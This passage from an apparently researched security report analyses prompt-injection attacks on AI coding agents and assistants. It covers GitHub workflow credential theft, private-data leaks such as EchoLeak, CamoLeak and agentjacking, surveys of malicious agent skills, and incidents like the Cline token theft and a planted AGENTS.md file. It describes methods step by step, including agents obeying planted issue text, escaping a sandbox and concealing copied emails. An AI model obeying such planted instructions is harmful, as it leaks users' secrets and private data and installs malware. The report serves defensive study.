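The token setting takes one line in the workflow and had no downside in these tests, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses GitHub's standard download step, with or without an AI agent. It keeps the token out of the folder where the agent could find it, but it doesn't protect the Gemini key, which is stored elsewhere. Restricting the agent's tools stopped every theft in the test, including theft of the Gemini key, but the agent then couldn't complete a legitimate task that required running commands.

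Neither measure prevents a corrupted review, because the agent can corrupt a review just by leaving something out. Removing Markdown files stops the attacks that use instruction files, but it also interferes with reviews of genuine documentation. It may not block every route either, because Gemini CLI and Anthropic's action can load commands or tools from other file types, which the researchers didn't test. The broader remedy is to ignore all agent configuration from an unmerged branch. But the agent's vendor decides which files count as configuration, and the list grows with new releases.

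The two zeros in the table are less impressive than they look, because every attack in the test came from an outsider and refusing to run for outsiders was bound to stop them all. Refusing also withdraws automatic review from the contributors a project has least reason to trust. GitHub can instead hold a workflow until a maintainer approves it, which prevents all nine attacks if the maintainer refuses but places no limits on the agent once the workflow is approved.

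The estimates of how much legitimate work is lost are rough because they come from only five tasks. A project whose reviewer works mostly on documentation would lose much more by removing Markdown files than the table indicates.

### PromptPwnd and Google's own repository

The weakness has also appeared in companies' live workflows. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* (December 2025) described GitHub and GitLab workflows that pasted text from issues, pull requests or commits into an agent's prompt while giving that agent powerful tokens. Daelman's employer, Aikido Security, found the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it didn't name.

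The named case was Gemini CLI's own repository. Its workflow used an agent to sort new issues, and the agent treated the text of each issue as trusted input. The agent also had a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests, so it could publish those credentials in a public issue. Aikido demonstrated the leak on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

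Daelman also found that, by default, the Claude and Codex actions run only when triggered by someone with write access to the repository. Projects can turn this protection off, which he calls extremely dangerous for Claude. The defaults were therefore safer than the headline suggests, and Daelman says only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable. Aikido sells scanning tools, but it also released free rules that let a static analyser find the pattern in workflow files.

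### Comment and Control and the vendors' repairs

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, disclosed a similar weakness, called Comment and Control, in three products. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* adds details about the fixes.

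| Product | What the agent trusted | What it exposed | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A pull request's title | An Anthropic key and a GitHub token | Anthropic rated the problem critical, blocked one command, expanded its documentation and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | A Gemini key | Google added protective instructions to the system prompt and paid $1,337 |
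| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue that a maintainer assigned to it | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then called it an architectural limitation and paid $500 |

In all three cases the stolen data left through GitHub, as a comment, a log entry or a proposed change, so the attacker needed no outside server. Copilot had three extra runtime protections, including a secret scanner and a network firewall, and the attack got past all of them. The agent has to be able to write to GitHub to do its job, and a firewall that allows this also lets through stolen data written there.

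Google's and Anthropic's fixes were narrow. Google left the agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked one command instead of allowing only the few that a security reviewer needs, and stated that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan believed the attack still worked in principle, but he didn't attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three vendors published an advisory or listed the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which left users of older versions unaware of it.

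A later finding supports Guan's prediction for a related Anthropic product. On 29 April, Microsoft told Anthropic that the general-purpose Claude Code Action could expose its Anthropic key when it processed an outsider's text. Anthropic had put the agent's command tool in a sandbox without the key, but the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still reach it. Anthropic blocked access to the files concerned on 5 May. Microsoft began investigating after it saw injection attempts in public repositories. In one, an agent added malicious web content to a documentation file and opened a pull request with it. Microsoft believes the person behind that attempt was using a copy of a larger project to test which injections work.

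Guan and Microsoft both obtained keys from Claude-based workflows through ordinary GitHub text, although all three Claude models in GitInject's tests refused every theft attempted that way. Both had tailored their text to a particular workflow, and Microsoft's also had to get around the model's reluctance to reveal a key. Isbarov and colleagues warn in GitInject that a failed attack doesn't mean a workflow is secure. They place their issue-based attack on Cline in the same class as the one behind an unauthorised release of Cline's package in February 2026.

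### Depi's report on Codex

Worty and Madder, whose company Depi sells supply chain security, reported the most ambitious attack of this kind in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (November 2026). OpenAI's public repository for Codex had a workflow in which a Codex agent suggested labels for new issues, and the agent treated the text of each issue as trusted. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow because OpenAI had turned off the write-access requirement that Daelman had described eleven months earlier.

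Worty and Madder write that they gained control over the publishing pipeline for OpenAI's official package, which developers download millions of times a month. Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a report in the Russian trade press, describes less complete control. In its own test environment, Depi got the agent to run commands, escape its sandbox and extract two of the job's tokens. The rest of the path to the release process ran through stored files that a more privileged build job trusts. Depi did not publish a malicious version.

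Two details make it uncertain whether the whole path would have worked against OpenAI. Depi tested the escape with a sandbox that let the agent write files, while OpenAI's public configuration let it only read them. GitHub had also restricted the ability of jobs started by untrusted events to store files for other jobs in June 2026. Antipov found no confirmation that anyone had tampered with the official package. It is serious that an outsider's issue could reach an agent in OpenAI's pipeline, but the takeover of the package remains unproven.

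OpenAI paid an initial $1,000 and replaced the agent with a plain call to a model with no tools for running commands. This goes further than Google's extra instructions or Anthropic's blocked command, and it suits the task because choosing a label requires only reading text and returning a word or two. A planted issue can still mislead the model, but if the workflow accepts only labels from a fixed list, the worst result is a wrong label.

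## Demonstrations of private data leaving through an assistant

The pipeline attacks mostly targeted the few credentials on a temporary build machine. An assistant that works through a person's account can reach far more, including private repositories, email and internal wikis. Between May 2025 and July 2026, security companies published five demonstrations in which planted text led an assistant in a shipped product to expose such data.

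These demonstrations are best read as case reports, like a doctor's account of a single patient. A good one shows that a leak can happen, and often how. It doesn't establish the success rate, because people rarely write up failed attempts. Companies that sell security products also have a reason to publish alarming cases.

### Three permitted steps

An assistant leaks private data in three stages, which correspond to the parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. It first reads outside content, then accesses private data that its user is allowed to see, and finally takes a permitted action whose result an outsider can read.

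Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows all three. The researchers used GitHub's MCP server to connect Anthropic's Claude Desktop to a GitHub account that had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game.

1. The user asked the model, Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. One of them contained planted text, which any GitHub user could have posted.
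2. The agent followed the text and read the private repositories. The server allowed this because, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, it works on the user's account.
3. The agent opened a pull request on the public repository and included what it had found. Anyone could now read the names of the user's private projects, a plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

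The attack used no bug in the server, and every step passed its permission check. Let $R(d)$ be the set of people who may read a piece of data $d$, and $R(l)$ the set who can read whatever appears at a location $l$. Copying $d$ to $l$ is harmless if

$R(l) \subseteq R(d)$,

because everyone who can read the copy could already read the original. Here $d$ was a private note about a salary and $l$ was a public pull request, so the condition failed badly. GitHub checked that the user could read $d$ and, separately, that the user could write to $l$. It had no reason to compare the two sets of readers, since it received two unrelated requests. Only the model's input connected them.

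Invariant Labs proposes letting an agent use only one repository per session, which would roughly substitute for the missing comparison. This rule would have stopped this leak, but it would also stop an agent from updating a library and the application that depends on it in one session. The company, which offers a tool for enforcing the rule, therefore overstates when it promises "full functionality within authorized boundaries".

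### Why the logs look normal

Code scanning was unlikely to detect any of this, because the planted text in the five demonstrations was in an issue, an email, an error report or a pull request description, none of which is code. Secret scanning looks for credentials, so it would also miss a paragraph about somebody's salary.

In the GitHub case, access logs would show the account's owner reading a private repository and then opening a pull request on a public one, both of which the owner might do on any working day. A network log would show connections to GitHub, a service the developer's employer has almost certainly approved. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) likewise says of its own attack that "every step is authorized", and concludes that no security control detects it.

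That conclusion goes too far. Invariant Labs published the agent's full transcript, which shows it moving from a question about public issues to private repositories. A monitoring tool with access to such transcripts could flag that change. In Tenet's attack, the agent also downloaded and ran an unfamiliar package. Software that monitors the laptop's processes might detect this, and a limit on outbound connections might block it. The logs are least useful when the data leaves through a service that the assistant needs for its work.

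### An inbox, a pull request and a neighbouring project

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant, separate from GitHub Copilot, that answers questions using a person's email and documents. The security company Aim found that an attacker could get in through the inbox, and called the attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how a single crafted email let an attacker with no account extract data remotely. The email got past the classifier Microsoft had built to detect such messages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, meaning the material the assistant had gathered into the model's input.

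Coverage of EchoLeak stressed that it was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to follow a link. But Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of an attack, already seen in a dozen products, that sends private data out in the address of a link.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* shows an attack that used a pull request instead of an email. GitHub lets people put comments in a pull request's description that don't appear on the page. Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub's website, received these hidden comments and followed instructions in them. The victim was whoever asked Copilot about the pull request. Copilot works with that person's permissions, so the potential loss depended on what they could access, which could range from very little for a student with no private repositories to thousands of private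 files for an engineer at a large company.

The researcher, Omer Mayraz, extracted an unpublished vulnerability report from a private project. He also extracted keys to Amazon's cloud service, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*. He could also make Copilot recommend a malicious package to another user. That attack needs no private data, and a developer who accepted the recommendation would add the attacker's code to a project.

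GitHub's pages load images only from addresses that GitHub owns, so that an image link can't carry data straight to a stranger's server. But GitHub also runs a service that fetches outside images on its users' behalf, and Mayraz used it to get the data out. Limiting images to approved addresses is a weak safeguard if a service at one of those addresses will contact others.

The attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects, also began with hidden text in a pull request. Manifold Security published the case on 21 July 2026. An agent reviewing the pull request read the text, fetched material from another project's wiki and posted it in the pull request. *Invisible Ink* (2026), a security vendor's account, reports that Manifold confirmed the attack with GitHub's Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Microsoft already had a protection against injected text but had applied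 it unevenly.

The agent was allowed to reach the projects whose data leaked because it was using the developer's permissions, as Underhill (2026) makes clear in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*. *Invisible Ink* describes them as projects that the agent "should never reach", but the pull request's author was the one who lacked access. Microsoft's *Azure DevOps MCP Server, Public Preview* lists wiki pages, work items, builds and releases among the things the server opens to an assistant. Many projects on the platform are private, so the attacker might well be a contractor or a colleague from another team, and the condition $R(l) \subseteq R(d)$ can fail inside a single company.

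### A fake error report

Sentry collects error reports from running software. Websites send it reports from their visitors' browsers, so the key for submitting them is public by design, and anyone who finds the key can submit a false report. Sentry's MCP server then passes the reports to coding agents.

Tenet submitted an error that appeared to include advice from Sentry on how to resolve it. When a developer asked an agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent followed that advice and ran a package that Tenet controlled. The package ran with the developer's privileges, so it could access cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. Tenet named the attack "agentjacking".

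Here the model only had to run one command, after which ordinary software could find the private data and send it out, whereas in the other four cases the model had to do both. Once the command has run, a model that handles private data carefully offers no protection, although a sandbox still might.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and adds that agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data. This seems to conflict with GitInject, published the same month, in which most models refused every theft requested in an issue or description. The results may differ because the planted text fitted the task better in the *Agentjacking* tests. A request for a credential has nothing to do with reviewing code, whereas a suggested fix is what a developer wants from an agent investigating an error. The two studies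 also used different agents and settings, so this explanation is a guess.

### The five cases side by side

| Case | Entry point | Data exposed | Way out | What the user did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server, May 2025 | Issue on a public repository | Contents of private repositories | Public pull request | Asked about open issues and let the tool calls run | GitHub later added a scan for credentials |
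| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Email from anyone | Anything in Copilot's context | Automatic, with no click on a link | Nothing beyond normal use of Copilot | Microsoft patched the service |
| CamoLeak, October 2025 | Hidden text in a pull request | Private code, issues and keys | GitHub's own image service | Asked Copilot about the pull request | GitHub disabled images in the chat |
| Agentjacking, June 2026 | False error report | Keys and tokens on the developer's machine | Program started by the agent | Asked the agent to fix errors and let it run commands | Sentry blocked one specific text |
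| Azure DevOps, July 2026 | Hidden text in a pull request | Another project's wiki | The same pull request | Asked the agent to review the pull request | Microsoft acknowledged the report |

(The dates are those of publication.)

EchoLeak was less exceptional than the label "zero-click" suggests. The other victims were asking an assistant to do part of their job, and they did nothing that security training usually warns against, such as opening an attachment or typing a password into a strange website.

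It matters more whether anyone had a chance to intervene. Claude Desktop asks by default for confirmation of each tool call, so a careful user in the GitHub case would have seen a request to read a private repository after asking about a public one. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the attack by checking what they approve. The researchers suspect that many choose "Always Allow" instead, but they give no figures. In CamoLeak, the data left when the chat displayed an answer, a step no one would expect to approve.

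### Repairs and disputed responsibility

Microsoft's repair was the simplest to deliver because it runs Copilot on its own servers. Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and customers had to do nothing. GitHub also fixed CamoLeak centrally. Mayraz found the flaw in June 2025, and by 14 August GitHub had stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images. As Legit Security describes it, this fix blocked the third stage of the attack but not the first two, so Copilot could still read a stranger's text and the user's private code in the same conversation.

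The GitHub MCP case has no comparable fix. Invariant Labs says that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub can't solve the problem with a patch, because the harness decides which tools to combine and when to ask the user. In August 2025, GitHub added secret scanning to the server, which checks tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). This could stop an agent from posting an access key in a public pull request, but it would not have stopped the original demonstration, because the leaked salary and relocation plan match no credential format. GitHub warns that the feature "won't stop non-secret data leaks".

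Tenet told Sentry about agentjacking on 3 June 2026, six days before publishing. By Tenet's account, Sentry agreed that the weakness was real but ruled out a fundamental fix as "technically not defensible". It did add a filter for one specific piece of text. The Next Web fairly describes the filter as treating a symptom, since it leaves the route open to any other text.

Sentry's position is more reasonable than it sounds. A service that accepts crash reports from strangers' browsers can't verify that each crash happened, and requiring a secret key wouldn't help, because visitors can see any key in a web page. Tenet also weakens its own case by blaming Sentry's MCP server for presenting reports as trusted output, but elsewhere attributing the flaw to the models and saying that nobody can patch it. If the second claim is right, better labelling by Sentry would help only as far as models respect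 labels. Sentry could still mark which fields an outsider can write, but harness developers would have to make their harnesses refuse to run commands that come from those fields.

### How far the evidence reaches

Each demonstration proves that a path existed in a particular product at a particular time. The version of a hosted product can be hard to identify. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a public record of EchoLeak, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product, with a dash in place of a version number. Once Microsoft had patched its servers, no outsider could repeat the experiment on the old system. The model in the GitHub test is identified as Claude 4 Opus, but it is several generations old. A current model might well ignore the same GitHub issue, but the server would still give a misled model the same access.

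High severity scores don't show that anyone has exploited a flaw. EchoLeak received 9.3 out of 10 and CamoLeak 9.6, but these scores reflect how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* found no evidence of malicious use of EchoLeak. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* relays Microsoft's stronger claim that attackers did not access sensitive user data. Microsoft holds the service's logs, so its claim carries some weight, but it would have the same difficulty as anyone else in telling a leak from ordinary use.

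Demonstrations can still be counted as real harm. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes CamoLeak as an incident. The entry cites "realized harm" in its explanation for one news article, but a breach risk and potential harm in its explanation for another. The private repository pictured in Legit Security's report belonged to Legit Security. Counting such entries as thefts will overstate how often thefts happen.

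Agentjacking is harder to classify because Tenet went beyond its own test accounts. Its report says more than 100 agents acted on false errors "in controlled testing", but also describes confirmed execution at organisations as large as a Fortune 500 company. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports over 100 real-world targets, and CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes the test as "successfully compromising several Fortune 500 companies". If agents inside those companies did run Tenet's package, this is better evidence about working environments than the other four cases. It still isn't evidence that criminals have used the attack, a question CPO Magazine leaves open.

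Tenet's largest number, 2,388 exposed organisations, counts those with a valid public key through which an outsider could submit false errors. To be at risk, an organisation also needs a developer who asks an agent to work on Sentry errors and lets it run commands. If $a$ is the share of organisations where that happens and $s$ is the success rate, the expected number of organisations where the attack would work is

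$V = 2{,}388 \times a \times s$.

With Tenet's 85% for $s$, this gives about 200 organisations if $a$ is 10% and about 20 if it is 1%. Nobody has published a good estimate of $a$, and the 85% may not hold outside Tenet's tests.

In August 2026 Tenet extended the attack to other services under the name "Ghostjacking". Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* cites figures that 42% of Fortune 500 companies use Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, and 48% use Datadog, which monitors running software. These are market shares and don't show how many companies are exposed, because a company can use Datadog without letting an agent read its alerts and run commands in the same session.

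## What registry surveys and incident reports have found

Tests and demonstrations show which attacks are possible, while surveys of published skills and reports of attacks on real users give some idea of what attackers have done.

Estimates of the share of dangerous skills range from 0.16% to more than half because researchers have counted different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, searched skills for risky patterns. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, ran suspicious skills to see what they did. *ClawHub Security Signals* compares the verdicts of three scanners on the same registry and cites an earlier audit of that registry by the security company Koi.

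| Survey | What it counted | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | At least one "vulnerability" | 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | At least one high-severity pattern | 31,132 | 5.2% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running the skill | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Koi | Skills judged malicious | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| ClawHub Security Signals | A flag from at least one of three scanners | 67,453 | 52.8% |
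| ClawHub Security Signals | A flag from all three | 67,453 | 0.69% |
| ClawHub Security Signals | The registry's own verdict of "malicious" | 67,453 | 0.3% |

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues collected the skills for their study in December 2025 from two registries that index public GitHub repositories. Their scanner combined fixed rules with a language model. They use "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and patterns that might enable harm, because the scanner couldn't reliably tell these apart. The term therefore covers both a skill that steals passwords and one that doesn't specify which version of a package it needs.

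Scanner errors don't explain the high figure. If $q$ is the share of skills flagged, $c$ the share of flags that are correct and $r$ the scanner's recall, the true share is

$\pi = \dfrac{q\,c}{r} = \dfrac{0.261 \times 0.867}{0.825} \approx 0.274$.

If the error rates from the hand-labelled sample hold for the whole collection, the scanner's false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, and about a quarter of the skills did contain something on its list. But the list is broad, and the highest rate, 67.4%, was among security-testing skills, which have legitimate reasons to do much of what the scanner looks for.

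The narrower figure of 5.2% covers patterns that, according to the paper, strongly suggest malicious intent. The second study gives reason to doubt that they do. For that study, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps.

1. Fixed patterns and a language model picked out 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials. In 762 cases they recorded a warning sign, such as the fake credentials leaving the machine.
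3. Two researchers reviewed those 762 separately and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both agreed. They confirmed 157.

Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as credential managers. The confirmed share is less than one-thirtieth of 5.2%, although the two studies drew on the same registries a month apart and share a lead author. Some of the gap exists because the second test was stricter, but much of it probably comes from harmless patterns that look malicious.

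The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a lower bound. The researchers checked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% of that sample to be missed attacks, which implies about 78 more among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers that did not fire during the 60-second test. If none of the candidates with dormant triggers is malicious, about 0.24% of all skills are malicious. If all of them are, the share is above 4%. Neither figure includes attacks among the 94,000 skills that matched no pattern in the first step.

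One attacker produced 85 of the 157 skills from a template, each posing as a different brand. Similarly, two accounts published most of the skills in MalSkillBench's registry sample.

### Language and code in the confirmed skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues found 632 problems in the 157 skills, 84.2% of them in SKILL.md, the file of written instructions. They conclude that natural language is the main attack surface. The location of the problems supports this, but a file of instructions can also contain commands, such as a setup step that downloads and runs a program. Only 209 of the 632 problems belonged to the four types the researchers class as instruction-level attacks, so at least 323 of the 532 problems in SKILL.md were of other types, mostly familiar from malicious packages.

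In one of their examples, a calculator skill with an innocent description contained a script that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. In another, an email skill needed no malicious code because its instructions told the agent to copy every message to an outsider and not to mention it.

Most skills fell between these two. Of the 157 skills, 100 contained wording meant to steer the agent's decisions, and 79 of those 100 also downloaded and ran remote code. Only 24 skills tried outright to override the agent's instructions, and 16 of those did not run remote code. Attackers on these registries mostly used language to support conventional malware, for instance by discouraging the agent from warning its user.

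These are all counts of published skills. They don't show how many people installed one, or whether the installer's agent followed the skill's instructions.

### Three scanners on one registry

ClawHub Security Signals contains the latest version of 67,453 public skills as of 31 May 2026. VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of them, and a static analyser flagged 6.6%. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that uses a language model to assess a skill's instructions and permissions, flagged 48.7%. Of the 35,600 skills with any flag, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the full set.

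The 0.69% overlap between scanners is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious. The scanners look for different things, so they rarely flag the same skill. VirusTotal mostly detects known malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector gives advice about risk and therefore also flags skills that have good reasons for broad permissions. For example, one skill that copies meeting notes to local files received a SkillSpector score of 100 and a clean verdict from the registry.

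In this dataset, agreement among the three scanners was a poor guide to the registry's verdict. The registry's automated review, which combines scanner results with other information about a skill, judged 206 skills malicious. SkillSpector had flagged only 14 of those, so of the 468 skills that all three scanners flagged, the registry judged at most 14 malicious. It judged the other 454 or more to be clean or merely suspicious. At least 192 of the skills it judged malicious had not been flagged by all three scanners.

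Any two of the scanners agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. All three had 468 flagged skills in common, compared with about 167 if each had flagged skills independently at its own rate.

SkillSpector flagged 14 of the 206 malicious skills, which the paper presents as a sign that SkillSpector and VirusTotal specialise in different threats. But the paper also notes that the other 192 had no SkillSpector result, so SkillSpector flagged every malicious skill for which it had a result. The scanners may well specialise, but the low count comes from missing data and isn't evidence that they do.

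The 0.3% is also uncertain as a count of malicious skills, because nearly all the verdicts came from a language model, GPT-5.5, and the release includes no human labels. The "malicious" group also includes tools that the registry blocks on policy grounds, such as one advertised as getting past websites' bot checks. Such a tool may be harmless to the person who installs it.

Koi found a much higher share of malicious skills, but it audited ClawHub when the registry was smaller. It counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 and later raised the count to 824 as the registry grew. The share can change within days when a few accounts upload malicious skills in bulk or the registry removes them. A survey taken on one date is therefore weak evidence of the risk a user faced on another.

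### Cline: a planted title and an ordinary install script

Unlike surveys, incident reports can show whether an agent acted on planted text and what followed. In each case, it helps to distinguish how the attacker got in from what then caused the damage.

Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, used an AI agent to sort new issues in its public repository, and that agent treated issue titles as trusted input. In February 2026 an attacker put an instruction in a title. According to the account discussed at LWN (2026), the agent followed it, and the attacker obtained the token for publishing Cline's package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The attacker then published a version whose install script also put OpenClaw on the user's machine.

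The attack used natural language to steer an agent only inside Cline's pipeline. On users' machines, it ran an ordinary script that did not need to mislead a model.

The damage was milder than it could have been because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, though a powerful and unwanted one. A reader in the LWN discussion asked why someone able to run an install script would choose OpenClaw over a remote-control tool. One suggested answer is that OpenClaw keeps running after the user removes Cline.

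### Amazon Q and Nx: malicious code that prompted an agent

In July 2025 an outsider got code into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension for VS Code. The code was meant to start Amazon's agent with an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error stopped the code from working and that no customer environment changed. The instruction was written in natural language, but ordinary code had to deliver it, and no agent is known to have followed it.

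A month later, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. They had obtained the publishing token through a workflow that inserted a pull request's title into a shell command, so the shell ran part of the title as code. The Cline attack also used a title, but that title reached a model, which treated it as an instruction. Static analysis can find the Nx flaw because the path from the title to the command lies entirely within the workflow file.

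The malicious Nx versions ran an install script that collected passwords, keys and tokens and posted them in public repositories under the victims' own accounts. If a command-line agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon was installed, the script also told it to search for valuable files. This use of agents was new, and reports at the time presented it as a new stage in malware. The theft didn't depend on the agents, however, because the attacker's code was already running with the victim's permissions and could have searched the disk itself. The agents may have made the search easier to write or harder to recognise.

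In both cases, malicious code prompted the agent directly, in the user's place, instead of planting text for the agent to find while working. Training a model to distrust issues and web pages would therefore not have led it to distrust the prompt. Better instruction hierarchies would do little against this kind of attack, though they would help in the Cline case.

### Agent settings that start ordinary malware

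SafeDep based its account of executable settings on the Miasma worm, which had affected 121 repositories by June 2026. In one of them, a commit presented as a routine dependency update added six files. Five existed only to start the sixth, a program that searched for cloud, npm and GitHub credentials and sent them to public repositories the attacker had created.

Miasma used an ordinary program to steal data. It is often listed among attacks on AI agents because some of the files were settings for coding agents. Those settings added points at which a developer's tools might start the program.

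Google Cloud describes a similar settings file found in what looked like a coding challenge. Opening the project folder in an editor could make the editor download and run the attacker's code. Someone first submitted the file to VirusTotal on 19 March, and for several days no security engine flagged it, although conventional scanners can read such files. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident response company, later confirmed that it was malicious.

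Software made for AI agents can also carry malware that doesn't involve the agent. Zanki (September 2026) reported in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* that attackers had compromised an OpenClaw plugin and a related Python package. Both installed programs that stole developers' secrets. The victims used AI agents, but the method would have worked equally well in a text editor plugin.

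### An AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes the best-documented case of an instruction file steering an agent on a real user's machine. The report combines this incident with the company's later experiments, and the two support different conclusions.

In one real incident, a coding agent on a customer's machine tried to install function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran. The company traced the request to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. According to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. The agent trusted it as project guidance. Folder trust offers little protection in a folder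 like Downloads, because approving the folder once also covers files that arrive later.

Here natural language did lead an agent to try to install conventional malware, which came from a campaign that had gone largely unnoticed for about two years.

Forever could not determine how the file got there, but it ran tests to see how it might have. The researchers built a web page that could save a file to a visitor's Downloads folder without asking. They also ran the customer's file with Codex in an isolated virtual machine, where the agent fetched and ran the real package. Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026) puts the rate for Claude Code at about half.

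The report's title says that attackers "are dropping" such files from the web, but the tests show only that they could. The customer's file may have come from a web page, a downloaded archive or another program on the machine. Forever writes that nobody had put it there, which it can't know if it doesn't know where the file came from. The executive summary goes further and says that the company "caught it on a real customer's machine", referring to the whole sequence, including the website.

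Forever also reports that about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and that it recorded more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. Elsewhere, the report uses "half" for a different and less alarming figure, the share of companies whose employees use these assistants at all. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its numbers. Even if accurate, the numbers measure how many people could be exposed, and only one planted file has been reported so far.

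### Documentation that named packages nobody owned

An AI agent can also install malicious code by following instructions that no attacker wrote. Many websites now publish llms.txt, a plain-text guide that directs AI agents to the site's documentation and often includes installation commands. In August 2026, the researcher Alon Hertz reported that some of these guides named packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Anyone could register those names and use them to distribute malicious code. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* credits Hertz's work to the company Pandex.

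Accounts of the survey differ on its size. Heaton's *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (2026) reports 8,265 files on 6,214 domains, 120 of which contained unclaimed names, in a total of 227 installation commands. Tom's Hardware reports 8,565 files and 237 references. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* also reports 120 domains. On either count, about 1.5% of the files contained unclaimed names.

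Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that only reported each installation and the process that had started it. The first report came within minutes, and dozens followed from large companies and startups. The recorded processes included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

Security companies routinely install newly published packages to inspect them, so a quick response alone could have come from a scanner. A process record that names a coding agent is much better evidence that an agent ran the command. It still doesn't show whether a person approved the command first, or whether the agent found the package name in llms.txt or in another page that repeated it.

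The agents installed test packages that stole nothing. TechRadar's headline calls the code "suspicious", which is accurate only in that the companies didn't know what it was. 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, reports that the researchers also found an npm package that was actually malicious, connected with a reference to Clerk, a login service. This shows that an attacker was in position, but not that any agent installed the package.

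Whether this counts as prompt injection is debatable. The companies wrote the instructions themselves in good faith, and the danger was that someone else might own the package name by the time an agent used it. A scanner that looks for malicious wording would find none. Companies could already run a much simpler program that looks up every package name in their documentation and reports those that don't exist or belong to someone else.

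It is also unclear how many agents read these guides. webhosting.today's *the file nobody watches* (2026) cites Google's statement that no AI system formally uses llms.txt, and studies of server logs in which crawlers rarely requested it. It adds that the risk requires only an agent that opens the file on demand during a task. Hertz's results suggest that some agents do, but nobody can turn the dozens of responses into a rate without knowing how many agents read the affected pages and installed nothing.

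The same problem has turned up in skills. Aikido's *agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* describes a package name that a language model had apparently invented. The name spread through skills to 237 repositories and drew real download attempts. (The match with Tom's Hardware's figure is a coincidence.) Aikido's researcher registered the name before an attacker did.

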